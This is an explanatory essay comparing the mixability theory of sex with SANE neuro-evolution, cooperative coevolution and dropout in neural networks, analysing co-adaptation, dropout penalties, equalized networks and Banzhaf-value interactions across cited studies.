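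According to *Game changing mutation*, a 2025 paper, the original work also did not prove that populations settle down. In the 2025 paper's model, the average fitness of a sexual population rises until it reaches a local maximum. In the table, A3B3 is a local maximum, because replacing either allele alone lowers fitness from 6 to 4.

Biologists raised broader doubts in the Simons Foundation's article. Sean Rice pointed out that sex probably also helps by producing new combinations of genes faster than mutation does, and that the two benefits would be hard to tell apart. Stephen Stearns, who admired the theory, said it still needed testing against genetic data. Livnat himself said the theory does not explain how sex survives in the short term despite its disadvantages.

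### Changing partners and fair shares

In the game between genes, every player receives the same payoff, the fitness of the whole genotype, because the model assumes fair segregation. *Sex as an Algorithm*, a 2016 review by Livnat and Papadimitriou, points out that this leaves no conflict between genes, in contrast to Richard Dawkins's picture of the selfish gene.

Mixability cannot explain why transmission is fair. A driver that works alone and harms its carriers, whatever other genes they have, has poor mixability but can still spread.

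Transmission can also be fair without much mixing. If a species had a single pair of chromosomes that never recombined, each chromosome could enter exactly half of the gametes, but the alleles on it would stay together permanently. Selection would then favour the best combination of alleles on a chromosome, even if those alleles were useless in other combinations.

Segregation also provides some new partners, so the two effects are easy to confuse. In Vasylenko and colleagues' 2019 model, each individual has two copies of a single gene. Segregation separates the two alleles, and fertilisation pairs each one with a new allele at the same locus. But each would still get a new partner if one of them got into 90 per cent of the gametes.

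### SANE: a pool of neurons

In the 1990s David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen built a learning system that applies selection to neurons in nearly the way that mixability theory describes for alleles. They called it SANE, for Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution. Earlier systems of this kind usually evolved a population of complete networks, whereas SANE evolves a population of single neurons, each with its own list of connections and weights. One generation runs as follows:

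1. Draw a fixed number of neurons at random from the pool and assemble them into a network.
2. Let the network attempt the task, and credit its score to every neuron in it.
3. Repeat this with new random draws until each neuron has been in several networks, and then average each neuron's scores.
4. Breed the neurons with the best averages, recombining their connections and weights and adding occasional mutations, and replace the worst neurons with the offspring.

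A neuron that depends on particular partners does poorly under this scheme. Suppose each network uses ten neurons from a pool of 100. A neuron that depends on one specific partner will have it in about one in 11 of the networks that include it, and a neuron that depends on two will have both in fewer than one in 130.

The neurons still do not all become alike. If one type took over the pool, most networks would contain many copies of it and lack neurons for the other jobs, so they would score badly. A neuron that did one of the missing jobs would then raise the score of almost any network it joined. Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1996) report in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Symbiotic Evolution* that the method promotes cooperation and specialisation, and makes the search less likely to settle on a poor solution.

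They tested SANE on the inverted pendulum, a standard problem in which a controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. SANE found effective networks 9 to 16 times faster than the Adaptive Heuristic Critic, which learns to predict how well each situation will turn out. It was twice as fast as both Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action, and GENITOR, which evolves whole networks. SANE's networks also handled new situations as well as the other methods did. GENITOR is the most relevant comparison, but it differs from SANE in other ways, so random partners may not account for all of the twofold difference.

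SANE resembles genetics more closely than ordinary training does, since successful neurons leave copies and offspring. It also has something like fair segregation built in, because every neuron in a network gets the same credit and no neuron can change how the program assigns it. Experiments with SANE can therefore show how random partners affect the parts of a network, but not whether random partners would stop a part that could get extra credit for itself.

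A later method, Enforced Subpopulations, keeps a separate pool of neurons for each position in the network, so candidates for one position compete and breed only with each other. *Accelerated Neural Evolution through Cooperatively Coevolved Synapses* (Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen, 2008) evolves individual connections rather than whole neurons.

### When good mixers displace the best team

Cooperative coevolution methods evolve separate pools of parts and score each part by how well the teams it joins perform. Wiegand (2003) concluded in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* that these methods are, in general, not good at finding the best team for a fixed task.

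In the simplest mathematical model, there are two very large pools. Each part's score is its average result across all members of the other pool, and its share of its own pool grows in proportion to that score. The model of sexual reproduction with complete shuffling is the same except for its vocabulary. If A1, A2 and A3 are candidates for one position in a team and B1, B2 and B3 for another, A3 and B3 take over as before, so the final team scores 6 and the better teams disappear.

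Wiegand called this failure relative overgeneralization. It happens when a mediocre solution still works fairly well after one of its parts changes, while the best solution works only if every part is right. Parts of the mediocre solution then score better on average with random partners. Livnat and colleagues describe much the same tendency as an advantage. Whether it is one depends on whether the parts will keep changing partners. Genes will, but an engineer who needs one finished team gains nothing from parts that would also work in other teams.

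Liviu Panait proposed scoring each part by its best result with any partner instead of its average. In the table, A1 and A2 then score 7 and A3 scores 6. He proved that with this rule and selection through small tournaments, the pools converge on the best team, provided that there is only one. But the table has two best teams. If A1 and A2 each make up half of one pool, and B1 and B2 each make up half of the other, random pairs score 7 half the time and 1 the other half. Their average of 4 is worse than the 6 that A3 and B3 achieve. Scoring by the best partner also rewards co-adaptation, which random partners discourage.

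A version that takes less computation tries each part with a few random partners and keeps the best result. With all the parts in the table equally common, two partners are enough to reverse the order, giving A1 an expected score of 5.33 and A3 5.11. Panait, Karl Tuyls and Sean Luke proved that enough partners can make the chance of missing the best team as small as one likes, but harder problems can require many. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* describes a test on strings of 100 ones and zeros, where the score was the number of unbroken blocks of five ones from the start of the string. A method that tried eight partners for each part got stuck before it reached the best string. It succeeded when the researchers made it change its pools more gradually, but still needed many more trials than a standard method.

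Several later remedies also change how a part is scored. In *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) have each learner ignore many of its poor early results, because these may be due to a partner that has not yet learned its role. In *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Colby and Tumer adjust each member's score and also steer the search. *Novelty Driven Cooperative Coevolution* instead rewards behaviour that differs from what the system has already tried, so that the pools do not settle too early on a team that is only good enough.

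## Dropout and the co-adaptation of neurons

In SANE, random teams determine which neurons breed. Dropout also gives each neuron constantly changing partners, but instead of breeding neurons, it uses gradient descent to adjust whichever ones are on in a single network.

### The procedure

Srivastava and colleagues train a network with dropout as follows:

1. For each training example, decide at random and independently which units stay on. The keep probability q is typically 0.5 in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, and 0.8 at the inputs.
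2. Set the output of every other unit to zero, and run the example through the "thinned" network that remains.
3. Work out the loss and its slope for each weight using only the thinned network. A weight that belongs to an absent unit gets a slope of zero from this example.
4. Average the slopes over a small batch of examples, each with its own random selection of units, and take one step of gradient descent.
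5. When training is over, switch on all the units and multiply their outgoing weights by q.

During training, unit i in the next layer receives

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ yⱼ + bᵢ

where yⱼ is the output of unit j, wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to unit i, bᵢ is a constant, and rⱼ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Since rⱼ averages q, the multiplication in the last step keeps the average input to each unit the same as in training.

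A network with n units has 2ⁿ thinned versions, so with 1,000 units almost none of them are ever trained. But they share weights, so a training step that changes one version also changes many others. Hinton and colleagues therefore also described dropout as a way of averaging a huge number of networks that takes little computation. If a network has one hidden layer and outputs probabilities, its final prediction is exactly the geometric mean of the predictions of all its thinned versions. Averaging different networks nearly always reduces error, so averaging could explain dropout's success without any change in how units depend on each other.

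### The comparison with sex

Both early papers compare dropout with the mixability theory of sexual reproduction. Srivastava and colleagues reason that a gene cannot depend on a large set of partners being present, so it has to be useful alone or with a few others, and that the same is true of a hidden unit under dropout. Hinton and colleagues add that sex favours several alternative ways of performing a function, each needing only a few co-adapted genes, even if none is the best possible. Fitness can then improve without coordinated changes to many genes, and a small change in the environment is less likely to cause a large loss of fitness, which they liken to overfitting.

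Both papers compare dropout to the breaking up of co-adapted genes, not to fair segregation. The usual keep probability of one half only superficially resembles Mendel's even chance. Two alleles compete for one place in a gamete, so raising one's chance of transmission lowers the other's. When dropout switches off a unit, no other unit takes its place, and a keep probability of 0.8 can work just as well. Hinton and colleagues got slightly better results by giving each unit its own dropout rate, based on how well the network performed when that unit was present. Segregation would no longer be fair if each allele's chance of transmission were set by its performance in this way.

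### Better test results

Hinton and colleagues reported these error rates on test data in 2012:

| Task | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.6% | about 1.3%, or 1.1% when also dropping pixels |
| Speech sounds (TIMIT) | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| News articles by topic (Reuters) | 31.05% | 29.62% |

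The speech and ImageNet results were records at the time. The digit comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout, because its first figure is the best published result for an ordinary network and the researchers also capped the size of each unit's incoming weights. Srivastava and colleagues later tested the cap with and without dropout in a single network design. The error was 1.35 per cent with the cap alone and 1.05 per cent when dropout was added. Dropout did not help with only 100 or 500 training digits. It helped with more, but the gain shrank when there were very many.

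Lower test error shows better generalisation, which can have causes other than reduced co-adaptation. On a small genetics data set, Srivastava and colleagues compared dropout with Bayesian neural networks, which average many networks, weighted by how well each fits the data. An ordinary network scored 440, dropout 567, and the Bayesian method, which does not randomly remove units, 623 (higher is better).

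Srivastava and colleagues looked for co-adaptation directly by training two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, on images of digits, one with dropout and one without. The hidden units trained without dropout responded to patterns of pixels that looked meaningless, while many of those trained with it seemed to detect edges, strokes or spots. They concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptations, and that this is probably the main reason it lowers test error.

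This is weak evidence, because they judged the patterns by eye and a unit that detects a clean stroke may still be useless without particular partners. The two autoencoders also reproduced test images about equally well, so the tidier features did not come with better generalisation in this experiment. Dropout also reduced the units' average output from about 2.0 to 0.7, which may have contributed to the difference in appearance.

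*Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (Bachman, Alsharif and Precup, 2014) came closer to testing the explanation. Bachman and colleagues trained a network to classify digits only with all its units on, and added a penalty for any change in its predictions when random units were off. Its test error was 1.08 per cent, against 1.05 per cent for ordinary dropout. They took this as support for the co-adaptation account, since the penalty was enough to reproduce dropout's benefit. But a network can also become insensitive to missing units by keeping spare copies of them.

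### Two neurons that share their noise

Mori and Mignacco calculate the relationship between neurons directly. In their model, a "student" network learns from the labels that a fixed "teacher" network gives to inputs. Each input x is a list of N random numbers. The teacher has M neurons and the student has K, and each network's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs. Each label is the teacher's output plus a random error with standard deviation σ, the label noise. Every training step uses a new example.

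If student neuron k is on, its weights change by

w_k ← w_k − (η/√N) · g′(λ_k) · (ŷ − y) · x

where η is the step size, ŷ is the combined output of the active student neurons, y is the label, λ_k is the neuron's total input, and g′ is the slope of its response at that input. If the neuron is off, its weights stay as they are. All the active neurons learn from the same input and the same error, including the part of the error that is pure noise.

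Mori and Mignacco do not track thousands of individual weights. They track overlaps, which measure how similar two sets of weights are. Q₁₂ is the overlap between the two student neurons in the simplest case, and R₁ and R₂ are their overlaps with the single teacher neuron. When N is very large, the overlaps follow differential equations with no randomness left in them, and simulations with N = 50,000 matched the predicted curves closely. The harmful correlation is the overlap between the noisy parts of the two student neurons' weights:

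Δ = (Q₁₂ − R₁R₂) / √(Q₁₁Q₂₂)

where Q₁₁ and Q₂₂ are the overlaps of each student neuron with itself.

In a follow-up, *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, Mignacco and Mori (2025) again compared keep probabilities of 0.68 and 1, with σ at 0.3. Dropout sharply reduced Δ and lowered the final error. They then let the keep probability vary during training and calculated the best schedule. It uses no dropout while both neurons are quickly becoming more like the teacher, then gradually lowers the keep probability once that progress levels off. With noisier labels, the initial phase is shorter and the later drop is steeper.

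For constant dropout, Mori and Mignacco derive the best keep probability early in training. With one teacher neuron and η = 1, their formula simplifies to

q* = 12 / (a + √(a(a + 32(K − 1)))), where a = 3 + 9σ²

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. With two student neurons, the best dropout rate is about 9 per cent when the labels are free of noise, 23 per cent when σ is 0.3 and 66 per cent when σ is 1. It also rises with the number of student neurons. At σ = 0.3, ten of them need a dropout rate of 68 per cent. Mori and Mignacco attribute this increase to dropout's role in reducing harmful co-adaptation.

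Dropout must also do something else in the model. With a single student neuron, the formula becomes 2/(1 + 3σ²), which is less than 1 when σ is above about 0.58, so dropout still helps if the labels are noisy enough. A single neuron has no other neuron to share noise with, so this benefit can only come from taking fewer steps and scaling down the final output.

The harmful correlation also differs from co-adaptation in the strict sense, because two neurons with the same noise would each work just as well if the other were removed. The model therefore gives good evidence that dropout makes the errors of neurons more independent, but little evidence about whether neurons rely on particular partners.

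### When dropout requires coordination

Dropout can even make neurons coordinate more. In *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, Helmbold and Long (2016) worked out which weights minimise the average loss under dropout. In one of their tasks, a network receives two inputs that are either both 0 or both 1, and it must output the number they share. Positive weights are enough to get every answer right without dropout, but dropout sometimes removes one input, so the total that reaches the hidden neurons fluctuates.

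A pair of hidden neurons can remove this fluctuation. The first responds to input 1, and the second responds to input 2 but has a negative weight from input 1, so it responds only when input 1 is missing. As long as either input survives, exactly one of the two neurons responds. Since dropout also removes hidden neurons, the network needs many copies of the pair. With a keep probability of one half, the network's average squared error under dropout approaches 0.1 as the number of copies grows, while no network without negative weights can get below 0.125.

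Helmbold and Long proved that in a wide enough network every optimum for this task includes negative weights, which they consider arguably a form of co-adaptation. That seems fair, because the second neuron's inactivity is useful only if the first is responding, and the neurons together cancel noise that dropout itself introduced.

The result is different in models with a single layer of weights. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) reports that dropout in these models strongly penalises large weights whose contributions often have opposite signs, as they do when one weight corrects another. If the contributions usually have the same sign, dropout encourages the smaller weights to grow and contribute more to the output. Hidden layers change the result because the network can use them to cancel the noise from dropout.

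### Noise in the training steps

Dropout changes training in two ways. Gradient descent minimises the average loss of the thinned networks instead of the loss of the full one, and each step becomes noisier because it samples only one thinned network per example. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separated the two effects by averaging the loss over k random selections of units for each example. Training minimises the same objective for every k, but the variance of the dropout noise falls by a factor of k.

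Networks trained to predict text performed much worse on held-out text as k, the number of random selections, increased. Even with 32 selections, the network overfitted less than one without dropout, so the changed objective was useful by itself. Wei and colleagues then added artificial noise to the training steps of a network that used four selections. They built this noise from the difference between the slopes for two random selections and scaled it so that the total noise matched that of ordinary dropout. This restored the network's performance to its level under ordinary dropout.

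The argument about absent partners applies to the changed objective. A unit whose partners are off half the time is just as exposed to their absence with 32 selections as with one, so something else must explain the part of the benefit that disappears as k increases. Wei and colleagues compare that part to the effect of training on small batches of examples, which also makes the steps noisier and often improves generalisation.

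The width of the network matters too. Suppose 4,000 neurons contribute equally to an output, and dropout keeps each with a probability of one half and doubles the contributions of those it keeps to compensate. The total then typically varies by only about 1.6 per cent from one random selection to the next, so the signal from which the remaining neurons learn barely changes.

Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, analyzed dropout mathematically in networks with one hidden layer, where each neuron's share of the output shrinks as the network gets wider. At ordinary step sizes, dropout in a very wide network is equivalent to running the full network, computing all the gradients, and only then choosing at random which neurons to update. Dropout's change to the training objective still has an effect only if the step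 size is inversely proportional to the width, which would make training impractically slow. Chizat and colleagues call the original co-adaptation account "hypothetical".

They also trained a network with 4,000 hidden neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart. Updating a random subset of the neurons, while using all of them to compute the answer, worked almost as well as dropout. When they also removed random neurons while computing the answer, performance stayed the same or got worse, unless the same neurons were left out of both the computation and the update, as in ordinary dropout.

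In the version with random updates only, no neuron had to work without its partners, so missing partners cannot explain most of the improvement. The neurons still learned at different steps, which makes their noise less alike in Mori and Mignacco's model. Both results make sense if dropout helps mainly by giving neurons partly separate training histories. However, the theory of Chizat and colleagues covers only shallow and very wide networks, and losing a few neurons changes a narrow network's output much more.

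### Redundancy

A network can also withstand the random removal of neurons by storing the same information in several of them. Srivastava and colleagues called this a poor solution, for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to protect it from noise. Better codes give the same protection with less repetition. Experiments are needed to determine whether gradient descent finds a better solution.

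Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained small networks on three puzzles at once. Each puzzle asked whether the number of ones among four particular bits was odd or even. The networks had between 16 and 128 hidden neurons, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. To count what a network represented, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the activity of a layer into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The number of effective features is

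F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity. If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, F is about 1.2.

The number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50 per cent, as the dropout rate rose. Narrow networks lost more than wide ones. Bereska and colleagues propose that dropout forces each feature to occupy several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features, and that the network loses the less essential ones. Marshall and Kirchner (2024) had already found that dropout spreads features across neurons in this way.

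Bereska and colleagues describe the finding as preliminary, and their measure counts features, not copies of each feature. Accuracy also fell as the dropout rate rose, so the network may simply have failed to learn some of the missing features. The experiment therefore does not show that redundancy made the network better.

Redundant neurons are not necessarily independent. Suppose n neurons carry the same feature, each with noise of variance v, and the correlation between the noise of any two is ρ. The variance of the noise in their average is

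v(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Averaging four uncorrelated neurons removes 75 per cent of the variance. If their correlation is 0.8, averaging removes only 15 per cent, and if they are exact copies it removes none. Copies therefore protect a network against the loss of a neuron, but not against an error they all share.

Redundancy can also protect co-adapted groups from dropout. Suppose a network contains 20 separate copies of a trio of neurons that are useful only together. With a keep probability of one half, at least one trio is complete in 93 per cent of training steps, so dropout puts little pressure on the trios to break up. Helmbold and Long's network is similar, with many copies of a coordinated pair. An experimenter could detect such an arrangement by switching off all the copies but one and then removing the neurons of the remaining group one at a time.

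## How dropout changes the influence of each neuron

Under fair segregation, an allele normally becomes more common only by helping its carriers leave more successful gametes. Dropout would do something similar if it made a neuron's influence on the output depend on how much the neuron improves the network. Dropout's effect on influence is easiest to calculate for a network whose output is a plain sum.

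### A penalty on large contributions

Suppose the output for some input is ŷ = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where neuron i's contribution cᵢ is its output times its outgoing weight. If q is the probability of keeping a neuron, many implementations of dropout multiply the kept contributions by 1/q during training instead of shrinking the weights afterwards, which simplifies the calculation.

A contribution is then cᵢ/q with probability q, and zero otherwise. Its average is still cᵢ, and its variance is cᵢ²(1 − q)/q. Since the neurons drop out independently, their variances add up. The average squared distance between a random number and a target y is the squared distance of its mean plus its variance, so the expected loss is

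(ŷ − y)² + ((1 − q)/q) · Σcᵢ²

The first term is the squared error of the full network, and the second is the penalty that dropout adds. Hinton and colleagues had pointed out that, with linear outputs, the full network's squared error is always lower than the average squared error of its thinned versions, and the penalty equals this difference.

If the target is 2 and q is 0.5, the multiplier (1 − q)/q is 1. Three networks that all give the right answer with every neuron on then have very different penalties:

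| Contributions | Squared error of the full network | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and −4 | 0 | 52 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the first network, dropout produces the outputs 4, 12, −8 and 0 equally often. Their squared errors are 4, 100, 100 and 4, which average 52. This network gets the right answer by cancellation, as colluding ensemble members do, and dropout penalises it heavily.

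But a single neuron that produces the whole correct output also incurs twice the penalty of two neurons that each produce half of it. The penalty does not include the target, so it depends only on the size of each contribution, not on whether that contribution makes the answer better or worse.

Some accuracy is lost as a result. If training can set each contribution freely, the expected loss is lowest when all of them equal

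c = y / (n + (1 − q)/q)

With one neuron in the example, c is 1, so the full network outputs 1, which is half the right answer. With two neurons, each contributes 0.67 for a total of 1.33, and with ten the total is 1.82.

This formula for the penalty assumes squared loss and dropout applied only to the last hidden layer. When dropout also removes inputs, the penalty can even be negative. Helmbold and Long give an example with inputs of 1 and −1, which cancel at both hidden neurons, so the full network outputs 0 when the right answer is 8, a squared error of 64. If dropout removes only the second input, the rescaled network outputs 8. The squared error averaged over all the random selections is 54, so this network, which fails because its inputs cancel, has a lower loss with dropout than without it.

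### Equalized networks

Real networks have many inputs and outputs, and their neurons contribute different amounts on different examples. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, analyzed networks with one hidden layer of linear nodes, which simply pass on a weighted sum of their inputs. If vᵢ is the list of node i's incoming weights and uᵢ the list of its outgoing weights, dropout adds

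((1 − q)/q) · Σ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖²

to the expected loss, where ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in u. The product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ measures the typical size of a node's contribution. Doubling a node's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes neither the contribution nor the penalty, so dropout limits a node's influence rather than the size of its weights.

Mianjy and colleagues call a network equalized if this product is the same for every hidden node. They proved that any network that minimises the expected loss under dropout is equalized.

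The proof compares networks that compute the same function. For a given total of the products, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. The total cannot fall below the nuclear norm, which depends only on the function. Mianjy and colleagues showed that for every such function, an equalized network reaches this limit. That network has a smaller penalty than any network that computes the same function but is not equalized, so the best network must be equalized.

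Equalizing the nodes can make them depend on each other more. Suppose a network with two hidden nodes should output 3x₁ and x₂, and take the product of the norms of each node's incoming and outgoing weights. If each output has its own node, the products are 3 and 1, and their squares add up to 10. In an equalized version, both products are 2, and their squares add up to 8. One node then sends 1.5x₁ + 0.87x₂ to the first output and 0.87x₁ + 0.5x₂ to the second. The other sends the same amounts, except that the 0.87 terms are negative, so the unwanted terms cancel when the two nodes' contributions are added.

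If one of the two specialists in the obvious design is off, the other still gets its own output right, whereas turning off either node in the equalized version makes both outputs wrong. The penalty is still lower here for the two co-adapted nodes than for the two independent ones, because avoiding the loss of the large contribution reduces it more than keeping the nodes separate does.

The penalty also changes the function the network learns. At q = 0.8, the best network outputs 2.6x₁ and 0.6x₂, and its nodes are still mixed in this way. At q = 0.5, it outputs 2x₁ and ignores x₂, and its two nodes are exact copies. This is a simple case of the proposal by Bereska and colleagues that dropout makes a network store important features in several neurons, which leaves less capacity for less essential ones.

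In experiments with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden nodes, Mianjy and colleagues found that the products quickly became equal during training, and faster at higher dropout rates. The theorem assumes squared loss, noiseless labels, and uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. It also describes the best possible network, which training may not find. The researchers proved that every local minimum is equalized too, but only for linear autoencoders that use the same weights in both layers.

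Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, extended part of the result to linear networks with several hidden layers. They describe the penalty as the variance of the output across random subnetworks, so dropout favours networks whose subnetworks produce similar outputs. In deeper networks, they could guarantee an equalized optimum only if the strongest pattern linking inputs to outputs is sufficiently stronger than the second strongest. Networks with a single output always meet this condition.

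Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, derived a similar penalty for networks with one hidden layer of ordinary neurons, which turn negative totals into zero. They define a neuron's flow, ψ, as the size of its outgoing weight times its typical output, and measure how evenly a network of n neurons shares the work by

φ = Σψᵢ / √(n · Σψᵢ²)

which is 1 if all the flows are equal and 1/√n if a single neuron does everything. They trained networks to tell handwritten 4s from 7s, with dropout rates of up to 75 per cent. Higher rates made the flows more equal and reduced the difference between training and test performance. Even without dropout, training tended towards more equal flows. They argue against Helmbold and Long that dropout does prevent co-adaptation, which they define as a few neurons dominating the network.

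By this definition, neurons that contribute 6 and −4 show almost no co-adaptation, with a φ of 0.98, because flow ignores the sign of a contribution. If one neuron contributes 2 and the other is idle, φ is 0.71. This is the lowest possible value for two neurons and so indicates the most co-adaptation, although the working neuron does not depend on the other. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "co-adaptation" means. Helmbold and Long were concerned with weights that correct for one another, which flow cannot detect.

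The pressure towards equal influence weakens as networks get wider, as Arora and colleagues also saw in their experiments. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) estimated dropout's effect from the course of training and found it stronger in narrower networks, though not consistently across designs. In Chizat and colleagues' theory, the penalty vanishes in very wide networks at ordinary step sizes. They suggest that anyone who wants the penalty should add it directly to the loss instead of using dropout.

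### Equal influence and equal chances

Fair segregation gives the two alleles at a locus an equal chance of transmission, but not equal effects on the organism. Even if one allele doubles its carrier's fertility and the other does nothing, each still enters half of the gametes. A network whose neurons have equal influence is more like an organism whose genes all have effects of the same size, which meiosis does not bring about.

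Under fair segregation, a better allele can replace a worse one completely, whereas the fairness imposed by the dropout penalty holds back the largest contribution even if it is the most useful.

Equal chances do matter in dropout, but for another reason. A neuron's influence depends on how reliably it is present, which is not the same as how much it helps. In the additive example, if neurons have different keep probabilities qᵢ, the best contributions are proportional to qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ). A neuron that stays on 80 per cent of the time then contributes four times as much as an equally capable one that stays on half the time.

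### Marginal contributions and the Banzhaf value

A more direct way to measure how much a neuron helps is to compare the network's performance with and without it. Let f(S) be the network's score when only the units in a set S, called a coalition, are on. The marginal contribution of unit i to a coalition S of other units is

f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)

and it can be very different for different coalitions. Take the neurons that contribute 6 and −4 towards a target of 2, without any rescaling, and use the reduction in squared error as the score. The squared error is 4 with neither neuron on, 16 with only the first, 36 with only the second, and 0 with both. Adding the first neuron to an empty network raises the error by 12, but adding it when the second is present lowers the error by 36. On average it improves matters by 12. The second neuron raises the error by 32 when it is added to an empty network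 and lowers it by 16 when the first is present, so on average it makes matters worse by 8.

These averages are the neurons' Banzhaf values. John Banzhaf, who was studying voting systems with unequal votes, proposed the measure in the 1960s. In a network of n units, the Banzhaf value of unit i is

B(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where the sum includes every coalition S of the other n − 1 units. The second neuron has a negative value even though removing it from the full network would raise the error from 0 to 16. A test that only removes parts from the full network would make this neuron look useful.

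Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* that dropout with a rate of 0.5 samples coalitions of units with the same weights as the Banzhaf value. For a given unit, each of the other n − 1 units is on or off with equal probability, so every coalition of them has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three other units, each of the eight possible coalitions appears 12.5 per cent of the time. At a keep probability of 0.8, the probabilities no longer match the Banzhaf weights, because all three units are on 51 per cent of the time and all off less than 1 per cent of the time.

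Dropout samples the same coalitions as the Banzhaf value, but it does not necessarily adjust neurons according to that value. Gradient descent uses the effect of a very small change in a weight, whereas a marginal contribution is the effect of removing a neuron altogether. In the full network with contributions of 6 and −4, the error and its slope are both zero, but removing either neuron would greatly increase the error.

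Dropout training adjusts each active neuron to suit the current coalition of active neurons, without calculating what the loss would have been if that neuron were absent. Averaged over coalitions, these adjustments push both contributions towards zero, including the contribution of 6, even though its Banzhaf value is positive. SANE comes closer to rewarding marginal contributions because it breeds the neurons whose random teams score best on average.

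### Weaker interactions

Marginal contributions can also show how much two units depend on each other. In a given coalition S, the interaction between units i and j is

f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)

For a given coalition, the interaction between two units is zero if each has the same effect whether or not the other is present. Zhang and colleagues average this interaction over coalitions and call the absolute value of the average the interaction strength. They weight coalitions as in the Shapley value, which gives every coalition size equal weight, but an interaction based on the Banzhaf value closely tracked the Shapley-based one during training.

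Zhang and colleagues argue that dropout weakens interactions because an interaction may depend on other units, which dropout can turn off. If dropout leaves five of ten surrounding units on, half of the interaction's components that need one of those units survive, as do 22 per cent of those that need two and 8 per cent of those that need three. They conclude that the total interaction shrinks, assuming that most of its components have the same sign. Otherwise, removing a component could make the total larger. For example, if one component is 5 and another is −4, losing the second raises the total from 1 to 5.

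The proof compares one network with and without some of its units off. Whether training with dropout produces a network with weaker interactions is a separate question, which Zhang and colleagues tested on small photographs. They trained two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and VGG-11, on a tenth of the usual data so that overfitting would be more visible:

| Dropout rate | AlexNet: interaction strength (×10⁻⁷) | AlexNet: test accuracy | VGG-11: interaction strength (×10⁻⁷) | VGG-11: test accuracy |
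|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7 | 66.2% | 9.3 | 61.9% |
| 0.3 | 8.8 | 66.6% | 9.2 | 61.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | 67.5% | 8.0 | 60.9% |
| 0.7 | 5.2 | 66.1% | 6.2 | 58.1% |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 57.0% | 2.7 | 28.5% |

Interactions became weaker as the dropout rate rose in both networks, but accuracy improved only slightly in AlexNet and not at all in VGG-11.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced dropout with a direct penalty on interactions in the loss. AlexNet's accuracy reached 70.0 per cent and VGG-11's 66.3 per cent, with interactions far weaker than at any dropout rate. This is better evidence that some interactions harm generalisation, though too strong a penalty reduced AlexNet's accuracy to 64.3 per cent. In another experiment, they gave 5 per cent of the training images wrong labels, which a network can learn only by overfitting. Interactions were 12 to 81 per cent stronger on the mislabelled images,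 depending on the data set.

These results concern what Zhang and colleagues call input variables. In the experiment with wrong labels, the input variables were image patches. In their main comparisons of training with and without dropout, they were the outputs of hidden units just before the dropout step, which feed into the rest of the network.

The measured interaction between neurons also depends on the score used. Zhang and colleagues mostly used the network's output for the correct category. If an output is a plain sum, each contribution changes it by the same amount whichever others are present, so the interaction between contributions of 6 and −4 is zero. If the score is the reduction in squared error, their interaction is 48. Weak interactions in the output therefore do not rule out cancellation. These interactions also differ from the correlated noise between hidden neurons that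 Mignacco and Mori calculated.

Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, give a simpler account of why dropout affects larger groups more. They consider effects that need k variables together and that no smaller group can explain. If each variable stays on with probability q, the chance that all k are on together is qᵏ, and the training signal for the effect shrinks by the same factor. A network also has many more opportunities to find accidental patterns in larger groups, because there are far more of them. For example, 25 variables form 300 possible pairs but 12,650 possible groups of four.

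To test this, Lengerich and colleagues trained networks on 1,500 examples of pure noise, so anything they learned was spurious. Dropout on either the inputs or the hidden units reduced the learned effects, most of all those that depended on several variables together. Stopping training early and penalising large weights did not specifically target such effects.

Dropout weakens real interactions in the same way. Lengerich and colleagues added k random numbers to each document in a classification task, along with an extra category that was the right answer whenever all k numbers were above 0.5. The best dropout rate was 0.375 when k was 1, 0.25 when it was 2, and 0.125 when it was 3. For predicting bike rental demand in New York, which depends on combinations of hour, day and week, the best rate was zero.

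## Mutual dependence in language models trained with and without dropout

Developers of large language models have largely given up dropout, mainly because these models are less prone to overfitting.

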